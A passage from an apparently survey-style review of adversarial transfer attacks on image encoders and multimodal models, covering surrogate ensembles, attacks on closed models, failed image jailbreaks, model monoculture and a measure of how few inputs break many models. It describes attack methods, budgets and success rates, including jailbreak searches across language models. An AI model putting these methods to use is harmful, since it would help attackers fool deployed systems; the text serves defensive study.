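| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% | – |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

Flipping and compression offered some protection against PGD but almost none against SIA, so a service that already compresses its uploads should not rely on that for security. Blur alone did nearly as well as the full defence against PGD. Dithering helped more against SIA, adding about 10 points. The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4 points in this task, and by more in others. PaliGemma's accuracy on open-ended questions without an attack fell from 77.1 to 66.9 per cent.

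The adapted attack was not very strong, so the small drop from 79.6 to 77.3 per cent is only weak reassurance. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to approximate it. Belousov and colleagues did this in a standard way, rounding the image when computing the model's output but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. As they describe it, the attack includes the rounding but not the blur, although the gradient of a blur is easy to compute exactly.

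Some of the results also suggest that the approximation worked badly. When the attacker rounded the image at every step, even an undefended model kept 91.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.4 per cent against the original attack. An attacker who knows more about a system should be able to do at least as well as one who knows less, but when the attacker rounded half the time and used the same three levels as the defence, the defended model scored 81.0 per cent, higher than against an attacker who ignored the defence.

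The perturbation budget was also only 3/255, compared with 8/255 or 16/255 in most of the attacks on frozen encoders. Dithering takes little compute and no retraining, so it is worth considering as an extra protection. But a developer should not rely on it alone until someone tests it against larger budgets and an attack that accounts for both steps.

### Hiding the model's identity

The simplest measure is to keep secret which model a system uses, which can make an attack much harder. According to Promptfoo's entry on a paper by Tan and colleagues, jailbreaks prepared on Llama 2 had almost no success against fine-tuned versions of Llama 3. The entry doesn't fully match the paper, since it lists Vicuna and Mistral among the tested models, while the main experiments used Qwen2.5 and Baichuan2. But Tan and colleagues also found that prompts prepared on an unrelated model did much worse. Li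 and colleagues saw the same pattern with text encoders used for search.

How much secrecy helps depends on how well the attacker can guess without being told. Let $q$ be the chance that the attacker picks the right model, $a$ the chance that an attack then succeeds and $b$ the chance that it succeeds after a wrong pick. The overall chance of success is

$$P = qa + (1-q)b$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the attacker guesses the model correctly and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If the developer names the model, the attacker's chance of success is 90 per cent. If the developer hides it and the attacker guesses a model with a 40 per cent share, the chance falls to 42 per cent. But if the attacker can query the system and fingerprint the model correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 86 per cent, so secrecy does very little to protect a popular model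 behind a public interface. It is most useful for an uncommon model in a system that outsiders can't query freely.

Secrecy can also be lost through a single careless disclosure, since employees, contractors and suppliers may all know which model a product contains. A company can change a leaked password in minutes, but replacing an encoder may mean training new heads, testing the whole system again and, for a search engine, recomputing the features of every document.

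Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, a system should remain secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A model's name makes a poor key because it has few likely values and is expensive to change. Lei and colleagues argue that their defence is safer in practice because an attacker would struggle to work out which two public encoders a developer had chosen. That may be true, but a developer should judge the defence by how well it works once the attacker knows which encoders it uses.

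Hiding a model's origin also hinders people who are trying to protect users. When researchers discover a weakness in a public model, operators need to know which of their products contain it, and customers and outside testers need the same information to judge their exposure. Records of models' origins are already poor, as Qin and colleagues found when they tried to identify the base models of text classifiers. If developers deliberately left out more names, tracing a weakness through the models derived from a common source would take longer, while an attacker with a good fingerprinting method would lose only some time.

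A company can keep an exact inventory of its models and versions and share it with customers and auditors who need it, while leaving those details out of error messages and public documentation. Licences that require attribution limit how much the company can withhold.

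## Wrong guesses, transfer attacks and the attacker's use of several models

An attacker who guesses the wrong model can still send the prepared input to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and its success rate varies widely. The adversarial passages that Li and colleagues prepared for one text encoder almost never worked on another, but some altered photographs fool an image encoder the attacker didn't use about as often as they fool the one used to prepare them.

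### Why an attack on one model can work on another

PGD moves an image in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. If the target's loss rises in roughly the same direction, the image will tend to mislead the target too. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put this into a formula. For a small change of total length $\varepsilon$, the target's loss rises by about

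$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

Here $\nabla \ell$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. The length of the target's gradient determines how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of the white-box effect that remains when the attacker uses the surrogate instead of the target.

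Suppose an image has only two values and the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. An attacker who knows the target can raise its loss by 5 with a change of length 1. If the attacker uses a surrogate with the gradient (4, 3) instead, the attacker makes the change (0.8, 0.6), which raises the target's loss by 4.8. With a surrogate whose gradient is (4, −3), the change is (0.8, −0.6), which doesn't raise the target's loss at all.

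Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers of handwritten digits and Android malware. For the digits, they trained each surrogate on 5,900 images and each target on a different 5,900. Surrogates produced more successful attacks when their gradients matched the target's more closely. Simpler surrogates also produced more successful attacks, because a complicated model's loss has many small peaks of its own where an attack can get stuck.

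The match is far weaker in large image classifiers than in the two-value example. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average cosine similarity of only about 0.006 between the gradients of different surrogates. Yet attacks computed on those surrogates fooled four defended models about a third of the time. The formula describes a single small step. Over many steps, the directions the models share probably add up while the others cancel.

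How long the surrogate was trained also matters. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved copies of a small image classifier throughout its training and developed attacks against each copy. Attacks developed against the finished model cut the accuracy of a separately trained GoogLeNet, another image classifier, to 26.6 per cent, while those developed against a half-trained copy cut it to 5.6 per cent. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, and one of the five surrogate architectures mostly did not benefit. Hubs mainly offer finished models, so an attacker who downloads a surrogate may not get the best one possible.

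Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that different models have similar gradients because of the data they are trained on, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). Images contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but that people don't notice. Models trained on similar data learn to rely on the same patterns, whatever their architecture, and an attacker can alter those patterns. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) supports this explanation. In its tests on models that interpret readings from body-worn sensors, attacks transferred better between models that had learned more of the same features. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured shared features by how well the target performed on the surrogate's test data.

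A bolder explanation of transfer is that capable models come to represent the world in similar ways even when their data and training methods differ. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes that attacks should then transfer more easily as models improve. But the evidence for this convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that better models look more alike when compared by which examples they place close together, but that another standard measure shows only a very weak trend. This explanation therefore has much less support than the one based on gradients.

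### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who isn't sure of the target can look for one alteration that works on several surrogates. The usual method is to minimise the average loss over them. Applied to Away From Start, which turns an image's features away from their starting point, it gives

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, f_j(x)\big)$$

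where $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are the surrogate encoders. The encoders may produce lists of features of different lengths, since each contributes only a single similarity to the average.

Suppose one alteration lowers the similarity to −0.5 on encoder A but only to 0.7 on encoder B, while another lowers it to 0 on both. An attacker who had only A would choose the first. An attacker who had both would compare the averages, 0.1 and 0, and choose the second, which is the better choice if the target might be either encoder.

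Averaging over several surrogates helps in two ways when the attacker may guess the wrong model. The target may be one of the surrogates, in which case the attacker has computed its gradient directly. If it isn't, the alteration is still more likely to work, because averaging favors changes that exploit a weakness common to the surrogates and so improve every term, rather than just one. An attacker with good information about which encoders are widely used could also give those more weight.

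Inkawhich and colleagues write that "ensembling" lets an attacker "further mitigate their risk of picking the wrong model". The models in this surrogate ensemble are the attacker's own copies, and the target may still be a single model. A surrogate ensemble differs from a defensive ensemble, in which a developer combines the outputs of several models to make attacks harder.

### How well the 2023 attacks transferred

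Inkawhich and colleagues used one, two or three encoders to alter pet photographs, then tested the photographs on other encoders. The table gives the accuracy of six zero-shot CLIP models on the altered photographs. All six scored between 85 and 95 per cent on the originals. In the model names, B, L or H gives the size of the vision transformer, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into.

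| Target | Surrogate: OpenAI L/14 | Surrogate: LAION H/14 | LAION H/14 and B/32 | The same two and DINOv2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI B/32 | 59.6% | 24.3% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI B/16 | 42.6% | 9.6% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI L/14 | 7.0% | 7.2% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| LAION L/14 | 52.8% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| LAION ConvNeXt-L | 61.8% | 18.0% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| LAION ConvNeXt-XXL | 67.3% | 26.8% | 19.7% | 7.7% |

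The published average accuracy of models that the attacker did not use is 16.4 per cent with LAION's H/14 as the only surrogate, 7.9 per cent with two surrogates and 4.0 per cent with three. The first average includes LAION's B/32, which then became the second surrogate and dropped out of the average. On the six targets in the table, adding B/32 reduced accuracy from about 15 to 8 per cent, so the second surrogate helped slightly less than the published averages suggest.

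In the row for OpenAI's L/14, a correct guess left the model with 7.0 per cent accuracy, and wrongly guessing LAION's H/14 worked just as well for the attacker. The three-model attack worked better than the correct guess, which is possible because a direct attack with 20 steps does not find the worst possible alteration. OpenAI's L/14 was the best guess because it was the most downloaded of these models at the time, but attacks prepared on it transferred worse than those prepared on any other surrogate in the study.

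The attacks transferred less well to the two ConvNeXt models, probably because these are convolutional networks, which process images differently from the attacker's vision transformers. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest including several architectures among the surrogates. Variety in training also helped in their experiments, where adding DINOv2, another vision transformer, reduced the larger ConvNeXt's accuracy from 19.7 to 7.7 per cent.

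Success also depended on the task. With the same three surrogates, the average accuracy on models not attacked directly was 1.5 per cent for Food101 but 20.5 per cent for the 20 ImageNet classes and 10.4 per cent for the 100 classes.

The attacks could cross from one kind of training to another. CLIP learns from images paired with text, DINOv2 from images alone, and SWAG, an image encoder from Meta, from images with loose labels. Inkawhich and colleagues trained heads to recognise pets on large versions of DINOv2 and SWAG and attacked them with different surrogates:

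| Surrogates | Accuracy of DINOv2 ViT-L | Accuracy of SWAG ViT-L |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two CLIP models | 38.1% | 11.0% |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 3.2% | 14.7% |
| Smaller SWAG | 70.3% | 10.6% |
| Two CLIP models and smaller DINOv2 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Two CLIP models and smaller SWAG | 30.6% | 4.8% |

Having another model from the same family helped a great deal in fooling DINOv2. The family hardly mattered for SWAG, since CLIP worked about as well as SWAG's own smaller version. Adding CLIP improved the result in both cases.

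The second attack in the paper, which makes random noise pass for a chosen class, also transferred. OpenAI's L/14, which the attacker had not used, assigned 77.8 per cent of the noise images to the chosen pet breed and 94.0 per cent to the chosen ImageNet class. Its detector accepted 69.4 and 82.6 per cent of them, respectively. These rates are high, since attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer have historically transferred much less well than attacks for which any wrong answer is enough.

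A correct guess still let the attacker make a fainter change. On the pet photographs, a direct attack often needed only about half the budget to do as much damage as a transfer attack at 16/255.

### When a correct guess matters

The attacker's two uncertainties, which model the target uses and whether the attack will transfer to it, fit into one formula. If $p_i$ is the probability that the target uses model $i$, and $T(s,i)$ is the success rate on model $i$ of an attack prepared on surrogate $s$, the expected success is

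$$E(s) = \sum_i p_i\, T(s,i)$$

The guess is correct when $i = s$. The earlier formula for secrecy, $qa + (1-q)b$, is a simpler version that uses one average rate for all wrong guesses.

Suppose a target system recognises pets and uses one of four models. The shares below are invented. The success rates are the error rates that Inkawhich and colleagues measured after each attack, so they include a few mistakes the models would have made without the attack.

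| Possible target | Share | Surrogate: OpenAI L/14 | Surrogate: LAION B/32 | Surrogate: LAION H/14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI L/14 | 40% | 93.0% | 66.3% | 92.8% |
| OpenAI B/32 | 30% | 40.4% | 96.4% | 75.7% |
| LAION ConvNeXt-XXL | 20% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 73.2% |
| LAION H/14 | 10% | 42.5% | 66.0% | 99.8% |
| Expected success | | 60% | 69% | 84% |

An attacker who picks the most popular model succeeds 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for one who picks LAION's H/14, the least popular. Even LAION's B/32, which no target uses, does better than the most popular model. An attacker who knew every target's model and attacked it directly with the same settings would succeed at most 97 per cent of the time, no more than 13 percentage points above picking H/14. Preparing on all three surrogates from the 2023 experiment would probably raise expected success to about 96 per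 cent, so the guess would hardly matter.

Concentration matters far more for text encoders used in search than for image encoders, because an attack prepared for the wrong text encoder rarely works. The passages that Li and colleagues prepared for Contriever worked on it at least 89 per cent of the time, but less than 1 per cent of the time on other encoders. If 40 per cent of search systems used Contriever, an attacker who guessed it would succeed about 36 per cent of the time, almost entirely on the systems that used it.

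### Using more surrogates

Most attackers in published research have used fewer than five surrogates, because every step requires computing a gradient from each one. Yang and colleagues avoid much of this computation by choosing a new small random subset at each step. In their main experiment, the attacker had 20 image classifiers and used four of them in each of ten steps. Each model has about an 11 per cent chance of never being picked, so roughly 18 of the 20 are used at least once.

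They compared this with using the same four models throughout and with using all 20 at every step. With a basic attack, average success on eight other models was 72.6 per cent with the fixed four, 88.4 per cent with the changing four and 93.2 per cent with all 20. Using all 20 took five times as much time and memory as using four. With a stronger attack, the changing four's advantage over the fixed four shrank to about 3 points. All 20 surrogates were convolutional networks, yet with the basic attack the changing four raised success on a standard vision transformer from 54.7 to 77.3 per cent.

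Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 surrogates and tried to make seven other classifiers see a chosen object. They found that the success rate followed

$$\text{success} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is now the number of surrogates, and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target and the object. Each doubling therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 1 to 2 surrogates helps as much as going from 32 to 64, which costs 32 times as many extra models. The rule must fail as success approaches 100 per cent, and Yang and colleagues saw the benefit level off in their experiments.

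Simply averaging the surrogates' gradients does not work well with so many models. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients increasingly pointed in conflicting directions, so their average shrank towards zero and the attack stalled. They got the logarithmic pattern only with methods that favour directions on which the models agree. The choice of surrogates also made a large difference when there were only a few, so the formula describes an average, and an attacker cannot use it to predict how well a particular pair will do.

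An attacker who can query the target can also use its outputs to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. In one experiment in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attacker started with equal weights on 20 surrogates and reached a success rate of 96 per cent within 50 queries. Estimating the target's gradient from queries alone usually takes far more queries.

### Closed multimodal models

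Every surrogate for a closed model is a wrong guess, because the attacker cannot download the model itself. Researchers have nevertheless used public image encoders since at least 2023 to attack closed multimodal models, which answer questions about images. The attacker normally picks a target image and alters a second image so that all the surrogates compute similar features for the two. The attack succeeds if the closed model, when shown the altered image, describes what is in the target image.

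Liu and colleagues used 12 public CLIP encoders. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they got GPT-4o to mention a cat in 99 per cent of images, but a car in only 52 per cent. Averaged over five kinds of object, the rate was 86 per cent for GPT-4o, 78 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 73 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 8/255, the averages were 47, 32 and 38 per cent. The test for success was lenient, because a description counted if it mentioned the chosen object, even if it also mentioned the original one.

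Later models resisted the older attacks much better, at least under a stricter measure. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, a 2026 paper on multimodal large language models (MLLMs), scores how closely the closed model's output matches the target image. M-Attack, an earlier method that uses three public CLIP models as surrogates, reached a score of 0.8 in 22.4 per cent of attempts on GPT-4o, 13.2 per cent on Claude 4.7 and 2.1 per cent on GPT-5.4. Two of those surrogates were among the popular models that Inkawhich and colleagues attacked in 2023.

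Attack methods have since improved. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reported an average success rate of 66.7 per cent on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best earlier method, MPCAttack, averaged about 45 per cent. Its surrogates were three CLIP models, DINOv2 and a small open multimodal model, much the same mixture of training methods that worked best in 2023. The gain was 31 percentage points on one version of GPT-5.6 but only 7 on Claude Opus 5, so progress against one developer's models does not carry over evenly to another's.

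Such attacks can also work through an ordinary chat window. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the web versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described the panda in an altered photograph as a dog. These are selected examples, and in another the models only began to report metallic or scissor-like features in a bird. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) warns that high success rates on the tested models don't prove that every other model is equally vulnerable, and that a provider's updates can change the results.

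Transfer attacks on closed models may succeed partly because those models' encoders resemble CLIP. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) altered images to make shopping agents ignore a price limit. The attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time on the CLIP encoder used as the reference, but 52 per cent on EVA-CLIP, a close relative, 45 per cent on SigLIP and 39 per cent on InternViT. Against GPT-4o, attacks using either of two open multimodal models alone succeeded 13 to 16 per cent of the time. Using both raised the rate to 41 per cent, and adding two more models raised it only to 45. The encoder test was preliminary, but it suggests that CLIP will become a less useful surrogate as developers turn to their own encoders. Kimi-VL, for example, uses one called MoonViT, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026).

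### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Attacks that make a model misread an image transfer to other models more easily than attacks that make it obey a harmful request. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) worked with more than 40 open multimodal models and optimised images to make them comply with any accompanying harmful request. Each image succeeded on the model it was optimised for, usually within 500 steps, but failed on almost every other model.

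Using several surrogate models together did not help. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group. It also did not help if the surrogate and the target had the same image encoder, so an attacker who correctly guessed only the encoder would have gained nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues did get some transfer between near-copies. When two models started from identical components and one received extra training data, a jailbreak made for one model raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the model it was made for. The effect gradually faded as the same model was trained further. Attacking eight close relatives of a target together raised the target's score to near the maximum, except when the target had gone through an additional training stage. An attacker who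 wants to jailbreak a multimodal model with an image therefore needs a close match for the whole system.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the difference between changing a model's input and changing its internal features directly. Two models can give the same answer to every input and yet arrange their features differently. For example, one might compute $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its list of features and $w$ its head, while the other uses a rotated version of the same features and a head rotated to match. Any change to the input affects both models' outputs identically. But adding $\delta$ to the features shifts the first model's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, where $Q$ is the rotation that maps the second model's features back to the first's. If the rotation is random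 and there are 1,024 features, the second shift is typically about 3 per cent of the first, and is as likely to help the target as to harm it.

They tested this on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Altered images transferred between the classifiers. Changes to internal features mostly did not, though changes in the first layer sometimes did. The results were similar when they attacked a language model with optimised numerical inputs that do not correspond to words. However, ordinary text jailbreaks could transfer. Text optimised on two multimodal models was tried on 14 others, and it succeeded on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the model.

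Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on the language model inside a multimodal system much like a change to its internal features, because the language model receives the encoder's output instead of words. That would explain the failed jailbreaks, but the attacks on closed models show that some altered images do transfer. The attacker's goal probably explains the difference. Most encoders represent a dog in a way that their own language models can interpret, so an image that several encoders represent as a dog will often produce the word "dog". There may be no equally common visual feature that makes a language model comply with a harmful request.

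### Attackers who cannot afford to fail

An average success rate is a poor guide to whether one particular image will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that this uncertainty makes transfer attacks much less dangerous than they appear. They give the example of someone who alters their appearance to get past an airport's face recognition system. An 80 per cent chance of success would be unacceptable to that person, who faces arrest if the attempt fails.

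To measure the uncertainty, they trained 100 target classifiers with the same architecture and data as the surrogate but different random starting weights. On small colour photographs, an average adversarial example fooled 36 per cent of the targets, and hardly any fooled them all. They then prepared matching examples on two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. Excluding examples that fooled no target, the two surrogates' examples had the same outcome on a target only 27 per cent of the time, or 14 per cent when the target had to give a particular wrong answer. Results on different types of target were also weakly correlated, at 0.24 between neural networks and random forests.

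The experiment probably exaggerates the difficulty. Katzir and Elovici used a method that places each example very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so a slight difference between models can make the example fail. Demontis and colleagues note that examples transfer better when the surrogate misclassifies them with high confidence. An attacker who combines several surrogates and uses the whole perturbation budget would therefore face less uncertainty, though some would remain.

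The argument also matters less to attackers who can try repeatedly with little risk, such as someone uploading banned images from disposable accounts. It applies best to the attacker at the airport, who gains more from a correct guess than the averages suggest. Katzir and Elovici regard knowledge of the target's weights as unrealistic in most cases. But if the target uses a downloaded encoder unchanged, an attacker who guesses the encoder correctly has those weights and can test each altered image on an exact copy before risking a real attempt.

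## How few attacks are enough to break many models

Some attackers want to fool as many systems as possible and don't mind which ones. The more models a single input fools, the more useful it is to them. Security researchers had a similar concern about ordinary software long before model hubs became popular. They called a population of near-identical computers a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop, which a single disease can wipe out.

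### The argument over Windows

The best-known version of the argument is about Microsoft. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Windows had become dangerous partly because almost everyone used it. It cited a market study that put Windows at 94 per cent of US consumer sales in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread rapidly between Windows computers because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare machines protect a company against random faults, but not against an attack that also works on the spares. The paper proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government. *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (Geer, 2005) cited a study in which the danger rose sharply once one platform reached 43 per cent of connected machines.

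Only part of this argument applies to pretrained models. A worm turns each infected computer into a new source of attacks, whereas an altered photograph that fools one classifier doesn't spread to the next. But an attacker using such a photograph also benefits from not having to guess which model a system uses, as Inkawhich and colleagues argued about popular encoders.

Critics replied that diversity also has costs. In *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that companies standardise to save money on buying, running and maintaining computers. If they used several systems, they would also have to develop their custom applications separately for each. He noted that airlines don't fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design fault grounding one of them.

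Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, accepted much of this, although he had helped write the 2003 report. He added that a network with two operating systems is open to attacks on either, and that two is "little better than one" compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grow. Computers running the same software also differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

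The objection about cost applies equally to a company that runs two encoders, because it has to test and maintain both. Differences in configuration probably protect encoders less than they protect computers. Developers put different heads on the same encoder, but an attack on the encoder's features can work with almost any head.

*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. Schneider and Ken Birman recommended going ahead, because experts can make one standard configuration much safer than thousands of improvised ones. Attackers would then turn to flaws in the shared software, so the two also recommended varying each copy automatically, for example by randomising where a program keeps its data in memory. *The Monoculture Risk Put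 into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends the same combination. The nearest equivalent for a downloaded encoder is fine-tuning, which gives each copy different weights, but attacks can still work on the fine-tuned copies.

### Shared algorithms and shared models

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nobody attacks it. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each. They choose in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate who is highest on its ranking. A firm can get its ranking from an algorithm available to both firms or from its own, less accurate, human evaluators. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the candidate the algorithm ranked second, so both hires depend on the same errors, whereas two independent rankings would contain different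 errors.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each of two hiring firms does better by adopting a shared algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if neither adopted it. The proof does not show how common or severe such cases are. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market, concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Developers could still face the same problem when choosing an encoder, because the most popular one may be the best choice for each of them even if they would all be safer choosing different ones.

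Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, applied the security argument to pretrained models. Almost all the leading language systems of the time were adapted from a few models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and inherited their flaws. Bommasani and colleagues warned that such a model, like an operating system, could become a "single point of failure", because adversarial examples made for it might also work on the applications built on it. They also saw an advantage in sharing a model, because the provider of a widely used model can afford better security than any one application's developer. If the provider makes the model robust, the applications may inherit its robustness.

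Models without a common base can also make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that sharing training data appeared to make the outcomes of different systems more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

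The most surprising pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Writer's later model, Palmyra X5, gives answers that closely resemble Qwen3's.

Random guessing is a low baseline for shared errors, because even unrelated models would tend to choose the more plausible wrong answers. Still, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for programming, where code from different models failed the same tests far more often than independent errors would explain. Both studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they can't show how many models a single attack would break.

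### Systemic Adversarial Robustness

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a direct measure. Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a chosen fraction of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool:

$$\mathrm{SAR}(q) = \frac{k^*}{M}, \quad \text{where } k^* \text{ is the smallest } k \text{ with } \big|C(v_1)\cup\dots\cup C(v_k)\big| \ge qM$$

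Here $M$ is the number of models, $q$ is the fraction the attacker wants to break, $v_1$ to $v_k$ are altered inputs within the attacker's budget, and $C(v_1)$ is the set of models that $v_1$ breaks. A model counts as broken if any of the inputs breaks it. If no collection of inputs reaches the chosen fraction, SAR is 1. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate SAR separately for each original image or request, then take the average. A low value means a few attacks are enough to break the chosen fraction of models.

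Suppose a pool has five models, and only three altered inputs break any of them. The first breaks models 1, 2 and 3, the second breaks 3 and 4, and the third breaks 5.

| Fraction to break | Inputs needed | SAR |
|---|---|---:|
| 60% | The first | 0.2 |
| 80% | The first and either of the others | 0.4 |
| 100% | All three | 0.6 |

Attacking each model separately would show only that all five can be broken. The result would be the same for a pool in which each model needed its own input, even though the SAR for that whole pool would be 1. Transfer tests would show that the best single input breaks three of the five models, but not how many more inputs the attacker needs to break the other two.

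### Estimating SAR

Finding the fewest inputs that together break every model is a version of set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. Here the items are models, and each set contains the models that one input breaks. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The attacker also can't list the sets in advance, because they must construct an input to find out which models it can break.

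Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy estimate:

1. Search for one input that breaks as many models in the pool as possible.
2. Keep that input and set aside the models it broke.
3. Repeat the search on the remaining models until enough are broken.

If a search breaks none of the remaining models, the procedure attacks one of them alone and gives up on that model if the attack fails.

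The greedy procedure doesn't always find the smallest set of inputs. For example, an attacker might have three possible inputs for a pool of six models, where the first breaks models 1 to 3, the second breaks models 4 to 6, and the third breaks models 2 to 5. The first two inputs are enough to break the whole pool. But the greedy procedure starts with the third, because it breaks the most models, and then needs both of the others to break models 1 and 6. It uses three inputs and estimates SAR at 0.5, when the true value is 0.33.

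A theorem limits this kind of error. If $k^*$ is the smallest possible number of inputs, $\hat{k}$ the number the procedure uses and $\tau$ the number of models to break, then

$$k^* \le \hat{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\right) k^*$$

The quantity $\alpha$ measures how good the attack is. It is 1 if every search finds the input that breaks the most remaining models, and 0.5 if every search is sure to find one that breaks at least half as many. Even when $\alpha$ is 1, the limit for the six-model example is 2.79 times the minimum, which allows up to five inputs when the minimum is two. The limit is therefore too loose to be much use for a small pool.

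The theorem also leaves out a more serious source of error. Nobody can observe $\alpha$, because that would require knowing the best input the attack could have found. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that guaranteeing any value above zero is NP-hard in general, even for a single model. A weak attack makes a pool look safer than it is, so low estimates are more trustworthy than high ones. If a researcher has three inputs that break every model, the true minimum can't be more than three, but a SAR of 1 may only mean that the attack was weak.

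### Digit classifiers

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained three pools of 20 classifiers each:

| Pool | What varied between models | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Low diversity | Starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Starting weights, training data and training settings | 98.3% |
| High diversity | All of these and the architecture | 99.2% |

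The attack used PGD to alter each image against all the unbroken models at once. With a budget of about 13 steps out of 255, the high-diversity pool had a much higher SAR than the other two, and it kept its advantage at larger budgets. Variety may not be the only reason, because 16 of that pool's 20 models were convolutional networks, while the other pools contained only simpler networks, which may have been easier to fool individually.

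In the next experiment, each of the 20 varied models continued training on 240,000 further images of digits, labelled by a common teacher, a more accurate classifier. Substantially fewer inputs were then needed to break 85 per cent of the pool. Attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, so testing one model at a time would not have shown the change. Because the models shared the new images as well as the teacher, it is unclear how much of the effect came from each.

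### Language models with a shared teacher

Developers often train a language model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek, for example, used outputs from its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that systems already share weaknesses because they are built on so few models, and that training on other models' outputs could make these weaknesses worse.

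Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a pool of six models, five Qwen and one Llama, and a more varied pool of eight from five developers. They compared the original models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and with versions trained further on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 100 harmful requests, they searched for altered versions that would make as many models as possible comply. The table shows the average number of attacks needed:

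| Pool | Fraction to break | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six models | All | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
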